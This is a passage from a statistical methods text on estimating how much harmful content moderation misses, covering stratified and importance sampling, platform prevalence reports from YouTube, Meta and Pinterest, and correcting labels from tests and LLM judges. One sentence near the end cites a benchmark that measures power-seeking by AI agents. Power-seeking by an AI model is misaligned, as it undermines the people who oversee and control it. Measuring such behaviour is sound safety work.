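Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, means little when violations are rare. To show this, Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that deletes comments containing any of ten keywords, and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. A filter that deleted nothing would have been 94% accurate. The keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

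Estimating precision requires labels only for removed comments. The keyword filter had a precision of 58%, and about 375 labels would be enough to estimate that to within five percentage points. Meta also measures its precision from samples of the content it has acted on. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Recall also depends on the violations that the platform missed, which are scattered among the comments still visible. If the platform removed R comments and left V visible, and p is the prevalence of violations among the visible ones, then

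recall = R × precision / (R × precision + V × p).

The keyword filter removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic. It left about 1.64 million visible, of which 4.1%, or about 67,000, were toxic. The filter therefore caught about 33,000 of 100,000 toxic comments, a recall of 33%. If the 4.1% rate were known only to within 20% of its value, the recall could be anywhere from 29% to 38%.

The hard part is estimating p, the prevalence of missed violations. Wei and colleagues give one in a thousand as a typical value, and at that rate uniform sampling needs about 96,000 labels for a 20% relative margin of error.

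### Banding the visible comments

The procedure starts with a classifier that scores every visible comment from 0 to 1. The analyst sorts the comments by score and cuts the list into bands of equal size. People then label a small random sample from each band, called a pilot, and the analyst uses the results to decide how many more labels each band should get. After people add those labels, the analyst multiplies each band's rate by its share of all visible comments and adds up the results.

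The score affects only which comments people review. A person decides whether each sampled comment is a violation, so a poor or biased classifier makes the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or low. The exception is when the pilot labels are used both to set the sample sizes and to calculate the estimate. If the pilot happens to find too few violations in a score band, that band gets fewer further labels to correct the error, so the estimate comes out slightly too low on average. Using the pilot labels only to set the sample sizes avoids this, but leaves fewer labels for the estimate.

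Wei and colleagues tested the procedure on the news comments. They used the language model RoBERTa as the classifier and revealed the existing labels as if people were supplying them. Uniform sampling needs about 2,250 labels to estimate the 4.1% rate to within 20%. The best version of stratified sampling needed about half as many, and the worst did no better than uniform sampling. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands covering equal ranges of scores. More bands helped only up to a point, because each one needs its own pilot.

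They then applied it to personal attacks in six Reddit communities in December 2022, labelling 50 comments in each of eight bands. The table shows the estimated prevalence, the number of labels they calculate would be needed for a 20% margin, and the recall.

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Labels, uniform | Labels, stratified | Saving | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 10% |
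| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 84% |

The savings are encouraging because the classifier was trained on data from a different community, r/changemyview. The recall figures are much weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues had no complete record of the removed comments, so they assumed every removal was a correctly identified attack. This makes each figure an upper bound. In r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments, the true recall could be far lower.

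The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. The 1.5% for r/legaladvice corresponds to six attacks among 400 labelled comments, and the study gives an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. A Clopper–Pearson interval for six cases in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, and banding can't explain so large a difference. The study's own calculation that a 20% margin would take about 5,000 labels also suggests that the intervals are too narrow.

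### The best split of the labels

Let band h contain a share Wₕ of the population and have a true rate pₕ. The analyst labels nₕ random items from it and finds that a share p̂ₕ is harmful. The stratified estimate is

p̂ = Σ Wₕ × p̂ₕ.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator in the special case where all items in a band have the same inclusion probability, so it is unbiased. The draws in different bands are independent, so their variances add up:

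Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² × σₕ² / nₕ, with σₕ² = pₕ(1 − pₕ).

One extra label in band h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this gain were larger in one band than in another, the analyst could improve the estimate by moving a label there. At the best allocation the gain is therefore the same everywhere, which requires nₕ to be proportional to Wₕ × σₕ, the size of the band times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It assumes that a label costs the same in every band. Putting these nₕ back into the variance gives a standard error of

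Σ Wₕσₕ / √n.

For rare events the formula becomes simpler, because σₕ is close to √pₕ. Let cₕ be the share of all cases that lie in band h, so that cₕ = Wₕpₕ/p. Then Wₕσₕ is about √(Wₕ × cₕ × p). The standard error of uniform sampling is about √(p/n), and dividing one by the other gives

stratified error / uniform error = Σ √(Wₕ × cₕ).

The sum is 1 if the cases are spread evenly over the bands, and less than 1 otherwise. It depends only on how well the score separates the cases from everything else, not on how rare the behaviour is.

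Suppose the company in our example has a classifier, and the 1% of interactions it scores highest contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The ratio is √(0.01 × 0.8) + √(0.99 × 0.2) = 0.09 + 0.44 = 0.53, so stratification cuts the standard error from 100% of the true rate to 53%. The best allocation puts about 17% of the labels in the top band and the rest in the low band, where most of the uncertainty is.

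With a better classifier that puts 99 of the cases in the top 1%, the ratio falls to √(0.01 × 0.99) + √(0.99 × 0.01) = 0.20, and the labels should be split evenly between the bands. The error is then 20%, or about 17% after accounting for the company labelling half of the top band. Moving 19 cases from the low band to the top one reduces the error by a larger factor than introducing the bands did. The classifier mistakes that most increase the error in an estimated rate are harmful interactions scored as safe.

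### When the low band comes up empty

The 53% error is an average over very uneven outcomes. With 80 cases in the top band, the company labels about 1,670 interactions there and finds about 13 harmful ones, each counting as 6 in the estimate. It labels about 8,330 in the low band and expects to find 0.17 harmful ones, each of which would count as 119.

| Cases found in the low band | Chance | Typical estimate of the total | Typical reported standard error |
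|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 80 | 22 |
| 1 | 14% | 199 | 121 |
| 2 | 1% | 318 | 169 |

The estimates average 100, as they should, but about 70% of the time the company will report a number below 100. Usually it will also report a standard error of about 22 when the true one is 53, because a band where the sample finds no cases adds nothing to the estimated variance. The report therefore looks most precise when the sample contains none of the 20 harmful interactions that the classifier overlooked.

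The error carries over to recall. Suppose the filter had blocked 300 harmful interactions in addition to the 100 it missed, so its true recall is 300 out of 400, or 75%. The company would typically report 79%, but about one time in seven it would report around 60%.

By the rule of three, finding no cases in 8,330 labels from the low band is compatible with a rate of up to 3/8,330, or about 356 harmful interactions among the band's 990,000. A uniform sample of 10,000 with no cases would have given an upper limit of 300 for the whole log. Banding has improved the estimate on average, but it can't rule out a large number of harmful interactions that look harmless.

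### Pilots, minimum allocations and wrong guesses

Neyman's rule requires the rate in each band, which nobody knows beforehand, but moderate errors in guessing it don't matter much. The table gives the standard error, as a percentage of the true rate, for several ways of splitting the 10,000 labels.

| Labels in the top band | Error if it holds 80 cases | Error if it holds 99 cases |
|---|---|---|
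| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 17% | 53% | 27% |
| 50% | 64% | 20% |
| 90% | 141% | 33% |

A company that believes its classifier catches 99 cases when it catches only 80 will split the labels evenly and get an error of 64% instead of 53%. Giving the low band too few labels is a more serious mistake. If 90% of the labels go to the top band, the estimate is worse than one from a uniform sample. A company that assumed the low band contained no cases would give it no labels, and its estimate would average 80 however many labels it bought.

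A pilot can prevent such mistakes if it is large enough for the behaviour in question. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless comment to each pilot, so that a band with no cases in its pilot still gets some labels. In our example, 50 pilot labels per band would be too few. Two times out of three, neither pilot would contain a case, and with the imaginary comments added, both bands would have an estimated rate of 1 in 52. The rule would then divide the labels in proportion to band size, with 99% going to the low band, and the error would be back at 100%. With 1,000 pilot labels per band, the error would be about 55%. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that larger pilots help most when the behaviour is rare.

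It also seems sensible to base the minimum number of labels in the low band on the claim the company wants to make. To show with 95% confidence that the low band holds fewer than 100 harmful interactions, the company would need to label about 30,000 interactions there and find no harmful ones, which is three times its whole budget. If it can't label that many, it should report the upper limit on harmful interactions in the low band separately instead of folding it into the total.

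### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube has the advantage of repeating the measurement every day. Its violative view rate is the percentage of video views that go to videos which break its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes the procedure. A classifier scores the videos, and YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet, such as very recent uploads. YouTube samples about 4,000 views a day, and trained reviewers judge whether the videos break the rules.

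Because YouTube samples views, a video's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views. Each day, YouTube resets how many views to draw from each band, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. These rates replace a pilot, and since the allocation doesn't depend on the same day's labels, it doesn't cause the slight bias described above. Barnett suggests a shorter window, such as 30 days, might respond better to sudden changes.

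Barnett illustrates the allocation with an invented population that resembles YouTube's, with an overall rate of 0.2%.

| Band | Share of views | Violation rate | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

These are Neyman's proportions. They give a daily standard error of 0.054 percentage points, and uniform sampling would need nearly 6,900 views a day to match it. Dividing the four scored bands into eight lowers the error only to 0.052, so Barnett considers five bands sufficient.

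For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube reported a rate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. (Barnett's conclusion mistakenly gives the rate as 0.01%.) The narrow margin is plausible because a quarter's samples total more than 360,000 views, which should contain more than 600 violations at this rate.

Barnett calls the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but had no access to the underlying data or code and did not assess the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The published confidence intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes either, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. The rate excludes spam and live broadcasts, and it changes with YouTube's rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports a slight increase after YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025. Google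 (2025) still cites the rate in its risk assessment for the European Commission as a way to gauge how well moderation works.

### Meta's prevalence figures

Meta also counts views. Facebook (2019) explains that content does harm when people see it, and that a few posts may spread widely while others stay online for a long time unseen. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimates that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook, and adult nudity and sexual activity 0.07% to 0.08%. These rates are roughly 7 to 21 times the rate in our example.

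Outsiders have reviewed the method more than once. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) reports that an advisory group found the methodology sound but wanted additional measures, similar to counts of crimes and victims. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor EY found the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 "fairly stated, in all material respects". EY assessed controls on how the company collects, moves, combines and reports its data (Meta, 2022). Such an audit is useful for finding errors like the bug described in Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), which let irrelevant data into the prevalence samples without significantly changing the results. It is less useful for checking whether the reviewers label correctly.

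The labels can matter more than the sampling. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Meta also announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, and those reports showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but some of it could come from the change in measurement.

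After Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically in January 2025, removals on Facebook fell by 79%, but the published prevalence hardly changed. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* concludes that either Meta had been removing posts that users would never have seen, or its prevalence measure misses much of the hate speech that they do see. The published figures can't show which explanation is right, because removals are counted in posts and prevalence in views, and calculating recall requires both in the same unit. Meta could find out by labelling a sample of the posts that it would have removed under the old system and counting their views.

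The institute also prefers to report exposure per 100,000 users. It estimates that every 100,000 Australian Facebook users see about 577,000 pieces of hateful material a year, or nearly six each. This describes the burden on users better than a small percentage does, but it restates the same prevalence, so any errors in the sampling and labelling affect it too.

### Facebook's model-based upper bound

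Many of Facebook's policies cover much rarer content, with a prevalence between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. On some days, reviewers find no violations in the roughly 1,000 items they label for such a policy. For its rarest violations, the company therefore reported an upper bound on prevalence instead of the estimate itself, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021). The true prevalence should exceed this bound only 2.5% of the time.

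Their simpler method pools labels from up to 30 days, about 30,000 in all, and divides the score range into K bands of equal width, usually between five and ten. It gives the violation rate in each band a Beta(1/K, 1/K) prior, which is like adding 1/K of a violation and 1/K of a harmless item to the labels. After reviewers find a violations and b harmless items in a band, the distribution becomes Beta(1/K + a, 1/K + b). The method weights the bands by their share of all content, adds up their means and variances, and sets the upper bound 1.96 standard deviations above the total mean. Because of the prior, a band without violations still contributes some uncertainty. A more elaborate version assumes that bands with similar scores have similar rates, so labels in one band also inform the estimates for nearby bands.

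Torabi and colleagues tested both versions on simulated labels. They used the real distribution of scores for two policies and a curve that experts had fitted to past data to estimate the chance of a violation at each score. For a policy with a prevalence of 3 in 10,000, bounds from the bootstrap were too low more often than the intended 2.5% of the time, and much too low with fewer than 20,000 labels. The new methods came close to 2.5% above 20,000 labels and erred on the high side below that. For a policy with a prevalence of 26 in 10,000, the new methods needed 50,000 labels and the bootstrap needed at least 100,000. The second policy was harder even though violations were more common, apparently because the chance of a violation varied much more with the score.

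The simpler method would also protect the company in our example from its overconfident standard error. Suppose the company uses two bands and finds 13 cases in the top band and none in the low band. The usual calculation gives an estimate of 78 cases, with an upper limit of about 120. The Bayesian calculation adds half an imaginary case to each band, which gives an estimate of about 140 and an upper limit of about 310. That limit is much more cautious, but the estimate is now biased, and about 60 of the 140 cases come from the imaginary half-case in the low band.

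If the company instead added a tenth of a case to each band, as Torabi and colleagues would with ten bands, the upper limit would fall to about 175 without any new labels. But if a low band contained 200 harmful interactions, its sample would still include none of them 19% of the time.

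## Importance sampling: Pinterest's daily estimate of harmful views

Importance sampling uses the same inverse-probability weighting, but gives each item its own chance of selection instead of grouping items into bands. Pinterest uses it to estimate what share of each day's views went to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year across several policy areas. A language model labels the sampled items, and no sampling design can remove its labelling errors.

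### Weighting items by views and score

Like YouTube and Meta, Pinterest measures exposure, so an item that nobody sees doesn't count. If item j had Cⱼ views that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, the prevalence is

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ.

Pinterest's safety classifiers also give each item a risk score sⱼ. The system combines views and score into a weight,

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε),

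and the chance that a single draw picks item j is pⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and scores matter. With both at 0, every item has the same chance. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the chance is proportional to views, which amounts to picking views at random. Pinterest sets both to 1, so doubling an item's views or its score doubles its chance. The small constant ε is a floor that gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. Items without a score, such as new uploads, get a stand-in value, for example the day's median.

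A computer draws the sample in one pass through the log. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/wⱼ, which tends to be smaller for items with a larger weight wⱼ. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, where m is the number of labels Pinterest wants to buy that day.

Weighting by score as well as views spreads the sample more evenly across scores. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, a companion study from Pinterest, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that when they weighted by views alone, about 80% of the sample had scores below 0.1, and each score band above 0.3 had about 2%. When they multiplied views by score, each of the ten bands had at least 7%.

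### The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the matching estimator in 1943. It divides each drawn item's views by the item's chance per draw:

θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ),

where both sums run over the m draws. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses the chance that an item appears in the sample at all. Hansen and Hurwitz's version uses the chance per draw, and allows the same item to come up more than once.

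In a small example, five items have 1,000 views in total. Two of them, C and D, break the rules and together have 150 views, so the true prevalence is 15%.

| Item | Views | Score | Breaks the rules | Weight | Chance per draw | Views ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.1 | No | 60 | 0.30 | 2,000 |
| B | 200 | 0.2 | No | 40 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | Yes | 80 | 0.40 | 250 |
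| D | 50 | 0.2 | Yes | 10 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| E | 50 | 0.2 | No | 10 | 0.05 | 1,000 |

Suppose four draws give A, B, C and C again. Half of the draws are violations, but the estimate is (250 + 250) / (2,000 + 1,000 + 250 + 250) = 14.3%. If the last draw had been D, the estimate would have been 1,250 / 4,250 = 29.4%.

The last column depends only on the score, because views appear in both the numerator and the chance per draw and cancel out. B had four times as many views as D, but both count for 1,000. Popular items affect the estimate by being drawn more often.

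Averaged over all possible draws, the numerator is 0.4 × 250 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 150 per draw and the denominator is 1,000, and both are correct. But their ratio is biased. With a single draw, the estimate is 100% if the item is C or D and 0% otherwise, which averages 45% rather than 15%. The bias shrinks as the number of draws grows, and an analyst who knows the total views from the log can avoid it by dividing by that total.

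Pinterest's one-pass procedure also never picks the same item twice, which matters for items with very many views. An item with 1% of the total weight would come up about 100 times in 10,000 draws if repeats were allowed. If it can appear only once, the Hansen–Hurwitz formula would count about a hundredth of its views. Dobi and colleagues therefore store the cut-off τ, the largest of the m results they keep. This lets them approximate item j's inclusion probability as 1 − exp(−wⱼτ) and use a Horvitz–Thompson estimator instead.

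### How much weight to give the score

Google's YouTube team had worked out the weights that minimise the variance some years earlier. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) shows that each item's weight should be its views multiplied by √g, where g is the true probability that an item with that score is harmful. This is Neyman's rule applied to individual items instead of bands.

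The formula for other exponents is simple. If the weight is views times g^α, and A(α) is the average of g^α over all views, the variance from n draws is close to

A(α) × A(1 − α) / n.

Replacing α with 1 − α leaves the precision unchanged, so the curve is symmetric around its best value, α = ½. Sampling in proportion to risk (α = 1) is therefore no more precise than ignoring risk (α = 0), and raising α above 1 is worse still. In our running example, the top 1% of interactions contains 80 of the 100 harmful ones, so the risk there is about 400 times as high as in the rest.

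| Exponent α on the true risk | Labels in the top 1% | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 53% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 400% |

Classifier scores are usually not probabilities, so an exponent of 1 on the score does not weight items in proportion to their risk. Dobi and colleagues tested several exponents on an artificial population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. Scores averaged 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for everything else. For each exponent, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items and measured the spread of the estimates. The table compares the results with those from sampling by views alone.

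| Exponent γ on the score | Width of the 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 54% | 4,300 |
| 2 | about 46% | 800 |
| 4 | about 157% | about 100 |

An exponent of 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and an exponent of 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. With an exponent of 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, compared with 1.9% at an exponent of 1, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide. These results fit Liu's rule, under which the best exponent should be a little above 2 because the true risk at low scores in this population rises roughly with the 4.5th power of the score.

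The *effective sample size* in the last column comes from a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish. If aᵢ is views divided by chance for draw i, it is

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all draws count equally. For the draws A, B, C and C above, it is 3,500² / 5,125,000, or about 2.4 instead of 4, because A counts for more than the other three together.

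In the simulation, an exponent of 1 cut Kish's figure by more than half while making the estimate more precise. The formula assumes that an item's weight is unrelated to whether it is harmful, but this design deliberately gives most harmful items small weights. The 10,000 draws gave an interval about as narrow as 34,000 draws by views alone would give. Dobi and colleagues nevertheless recommend planning a sample by putting Kish's figure into the usual formula for a standard error. In this simulation, that would lead a team to collect about eight times as many labels as it needs. Kish's figure seems more useful as a warning that a few items have very large weights.

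Harmless items with very low scores probably caused the poor estimate at an exponent of 4. When one was sampled, it greatly inflated the estimated total number of views. The simulation's published settings imply that dividing by the true total would have prevented this and made the interval narrower than with an exponent of 1. Relying on that would be risky, because hardly any violations in the simulation had very low scores. In our running example, a fifth of the harmful interactions look harmless, and too high an exponent ruins the estimate even though the company knows the size of its log.

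Liu recommends a safeguard called defensive importance sampling. The analyst draws a share λ of the sample in proportion to views alone and the rest by the chosen weights, so no item can count for more than 1/λ times what it would in a sample drawn entirely by views. If the company in our example sampled in proportion to risk, its standard error would be 100% of the true rate. Taking half of the draws uniformly would reduce this to 59%. Pinterest's floor protects much less. In the simulation ε is one in a million, so an item with a score of zero could enter the sample but almost never would.

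Facebook's *ml_sampler*, an open-source tool that the company archived in 2021, offers another compromise, sampling about equally from all score levels. In its demonstration, sampling in proportion to the score gave the narrowest error bars with a good classifier but had a higher variance with a poor one. Equal sampling gave the best trade-off across classifiers of different quality. Dobi and colleagues advise teams to try exponents of 0 and 1 for a few days, then use the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

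### When the classifier gets worse

Classifiers lose accuracy as users and content change. To test the effect, Dobi and colleagues reused the same artificial items but made the scores of violations overlap more with those of other items. They kept the exponent at 1 and drew 10,000 items at a time.

| Loss of accuracy | Bias, relative to the true rate | Interval width | Violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
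| None | −0.2% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 0.0% | 127% | 1.2% |
| Severe | +0.2% | 163% | 0.8% |

The bias stayed below 0.3%, within the simulation's noise. The estimates became less precise, but even after the severe loss the interval was about 12% narrower than with views alone. Kish's effective sample size did not reveal the problem, since it stayed at 43% of the sample and then rose to 49%. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations it finds.

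The result is reassuring about a classifier that gradually becomes outdated, but it is weaker evidence about people who learn to evade the classifier. They would push harmful items towards the very lowest scores, where even the severe version of the test put few violations.

### What Pinterest can detect in production

The production figures support part of the simulation. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, adding the score to the weights increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential and has not published how much narrower the intervals became. The interval can narrow by at most a factor of the square root of the increase, which would happen if every violation in the sample had the same weight. A sixfold increase can therefore narrow the interval by at most 59%, and an 11.4-fold increase by at most 70%.

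Pinterest also reports its *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest change that a statistical test would pick up 80% of the time, given a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It compares the average of one seven-day period with that of another. If h is half the width of the daily 95% interval, the smallest detectable change relative to the current rate is

(1.96 + 0.84) / 1.96 × √(2/7) × h/θ ≈ 0.76 × h/θ.

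Rearranging the formula gives a rough lower limit on the confidential rates. Detecting a small change requires a certain number of violations in the daily sample, and dividing by the production gain gives the corresponding share of all views. The last column of the table shows these limits, assuming the letters stand for the same policy areas in both sets of published figures.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Smallest detectable change | Implied prevalence, at least |
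|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% | 0.05% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

These limits are about 5 to 80 times the rate in our running example, so Pinterest's results don't show that the method works at one in ten thousand. If the company in the example labelled 10,000 interactions from a similar log every day, with the best weights for its classifier, it could detect only week-to-week changes of about 80% or more. Detecting a 6% change would take about 1.8 million labels a day, more than there are interactions in the log.

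The formula also assumes that the errors on different days are independent. If the errors on every pair of days in a week had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the weekly average would be 2.2 times as large. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations. They find that in many policy areas, shifts in topics and inconsistent labelling cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does, and buying more labels doesn't help with either.

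### One item can decide the day's result

When both exponents are 1, each violation adds to the estimate

(average score over all views / the item's own score) / number of draws.

With an average score of 0.2 and 10,000 draws, a sampled violation with a score of 0.8 adds 0.0025 percentage points to the estimated rate. A violation with a score of 0.02 adds 0.1 points, 40 times as much. That is a fifth of the 0.5% rate Pinterest simulated. If the true rate were 0.01%, this one item would make the estimate more than ten times too high.

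Very popular items can have a similar effect for a different reason. If one harmful image gets 0.1% of all views in a day, it raises the true rate by 0.1 percentage points. The image is almost certain to be in the sample, so whether it is labelled correctly changes the day's estimate by the same amount.

Pinterest flags days on which a few items dominate the estimate. When the weekly figure moves by more than the minimum detectable effect, the system alerts a staff member. The language model then relabels the same items, and policy experts review the violations that contribute most. If a popular violation appears several days in a row, the experts decide whether it reflects an unclear rule, a new kind of abuse or a labelling mistake.

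Checking a label in this way is reasonable, but dropping a correctly labelled item because its weight is large would be a mistake, since the average is right only if the occasional high estimates are included. As with two bands, the company in our example would usually report about 80 harmful interactions and occasionally about 199. If it discarded the high results as outliers, its estimates would average about 80 instead of 100. Checking labels only after increases can also cause bias, because the experts would correct false alarms on high days and leave them in place on low ones.

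As with score bands, the reported standard error is too small when the sample contains few heavy items. In Liu's example of 10,000 draws, the low-risk group is expected to contain 6.7 violations. About a third of the time it contains five or fewer, and the reported standard error is then at least 9% too small. Importance sampling makes this worse because it takes fewer items from such groups. Pinterest supplements the usual formula with the bootstrap, but Torabi and colleagues found that the bootstrap has the same weakness. For YouTube, Liu preferred a version of Wilson's interval that combines the score bands.

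### Bands or individual weights

With the same sampling rates, the two designs are almost equally precise. If the company in our example gives each interaction in the top 1% about 20 times the weight of the others, the standard error is about 5.3 in 100,000, the same as with two bands. The only difference is that the number of labels in the top band is now random, about 1,675 give or take 37, and this changes the standard error by less than 0.1%. Using the exact score probably doesn't improve precision much either, since extra bands hardly helped in Barnett's test.

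Bands are easier to audit, because an outsider can check the number of labels and violations in each one without recalculating millions of weights. They also make the estimate less sensitive to missing labels. Suppose reviewers finish the top 1% but only half of the other sampled interactions before the deadline. The stratified estimate still averages 100 per million, provided the unfinished items are a random half. Pinterest's ratio estimator would give about 178 per million if it left out the missing items, because the denominator would lose half of the low-risk interactions while the numerator would lose only 10 of the 100 harmful ones. Analysts can fix this by sorting the sample into bands afterwards and calculating a rate for each, a method called post-stratification. Liu adds that wide bands make it easier to combine results from different versions of a classifier, since fewer items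 change bands.

Individual weights are more convenient when items differ greatly in views, when there are no obvious places to divide the scores, or when many teams want different breakdowns. Pinterest stores how many views each sampled item received in each country and part of the site. It can estimate the rate for any of these by counting only the relevant views, without drawing a new sample. The precision of a breakdown still depends on how many violations fall into it. In our example, a daily sample drawn with the best weights contains about 13 or 14 harmful interactions, so usually one or none would come from a country with 5% of the traffic.

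Xu and colleagues also use the sample to evaluate experiments, in which Pinterest shows different versions of the site to different users. They use the daily labels to estimate the share of violations or other content of interest in each score band. They then multiply these shares by each user group's views in each band, which requires no new labels. The system covers about 250 groups a day. In about 300 checks against label-based estimates, its 95% interval contained the label-based estimate 92% of the time.

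The method adds an assumption that items with the same score are equally likely to belong to the category whichever group sees them. Xu and colleagues warn that this can fail across topics. Among images with the same score for being AI-generated, those in art may be more likely to be AI-generated than those in home decoration. The method also overstated the effect of an experiment that filtered out high-scoring items in two categories. It estimated reductions of 27% and 36%, while labels from the experiment itself gave 19% and 24%, possibly because the filter used the same score as the estimate.

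## Label errors when almost everything is harmless

In early April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. Dividing the county's deaths by the estimated number of infections gave a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, whereas estimates from areas with outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

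False positives could account for nearly all of the positive results. The team's evidence on false positives came from 401 samples known to be free of antibodies, 2 of which tested positive. That is a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would give about 17 false positives among 3,330 people, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate extends to 1.8%. The statistician Andrew Gelman told The Stanford Daily that a rate of 1.5% would produce 50 positives by chance alone.

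Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data with a model that estimated the infection rate and the test's error rates together. Their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 1.8%. In a shorter note, *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias* (2020), they wrote that the data were consistent with both the original figures and an infection rate near zero.

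Bendavid's team then collected more evidence on the test. Across 13 studies, 16 of 3,324 antibody-free samples tested positive. The false positive rate was again 0.5%, but this estimate was apparently much more certain. The final version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), gives an infection rate of 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) before the demographic adjustment and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.2%) after it.

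Pooling the studies assumes that the test had the same false-positive rate in all of them. Gelman's blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) lists the results separately. Seven studies found no false positives in 2,412 samples, and the other six found 16 in 912, or 1.8%. Sorting studies by their results exaggerates the contrast, but Gelman and Carpenter report that the data don't fit a single rate. When they let the error rates vary between studies, their interval for the infection rate was 0.1% to 2.1%. That interval depended on an assumption about how much the test's recall varies, because only three studies had measured recall. A weaker assumption raised the upper limit to 16%.

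### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let p be the true rate, r the recall of the test and f its false-positive rate. (Medical papers call recall *sensitivity*, and call 1 − f *specificity*.) A positive result comes either from a true case that the test catches, with probability r × p, or from a harmless one that it gets wrong, with probability f × (1 − p). The measured rate m is therefore

m = r × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (r − f) × p.

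Solving for p gives the correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the survey's 1.5% becomes 0.010 / 0.795, or 1.3%. The estimate would be 1.9% if the false-positive rate were 0, zero if it were 1.5%, and negative if it were 2%. Recall matters much less here, since raising it from 80% to 90% only lowers the estimate from 1.3% to 1.1%.

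The same formula applies if we replace the antibody test with a *judge*, a language model that labels items in place of a person. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the formula with confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in r and f. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark for power-seeking by AI agents, corrects its judge's figures this way, using runs that people had also labelled.

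### A judge at one in ten thousand

Suppose the company in our example has a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and runs it on all 1,000,000 interactions. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful interactions and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The total is about 1,090, roughly eleven times the true number of harmful interactions.

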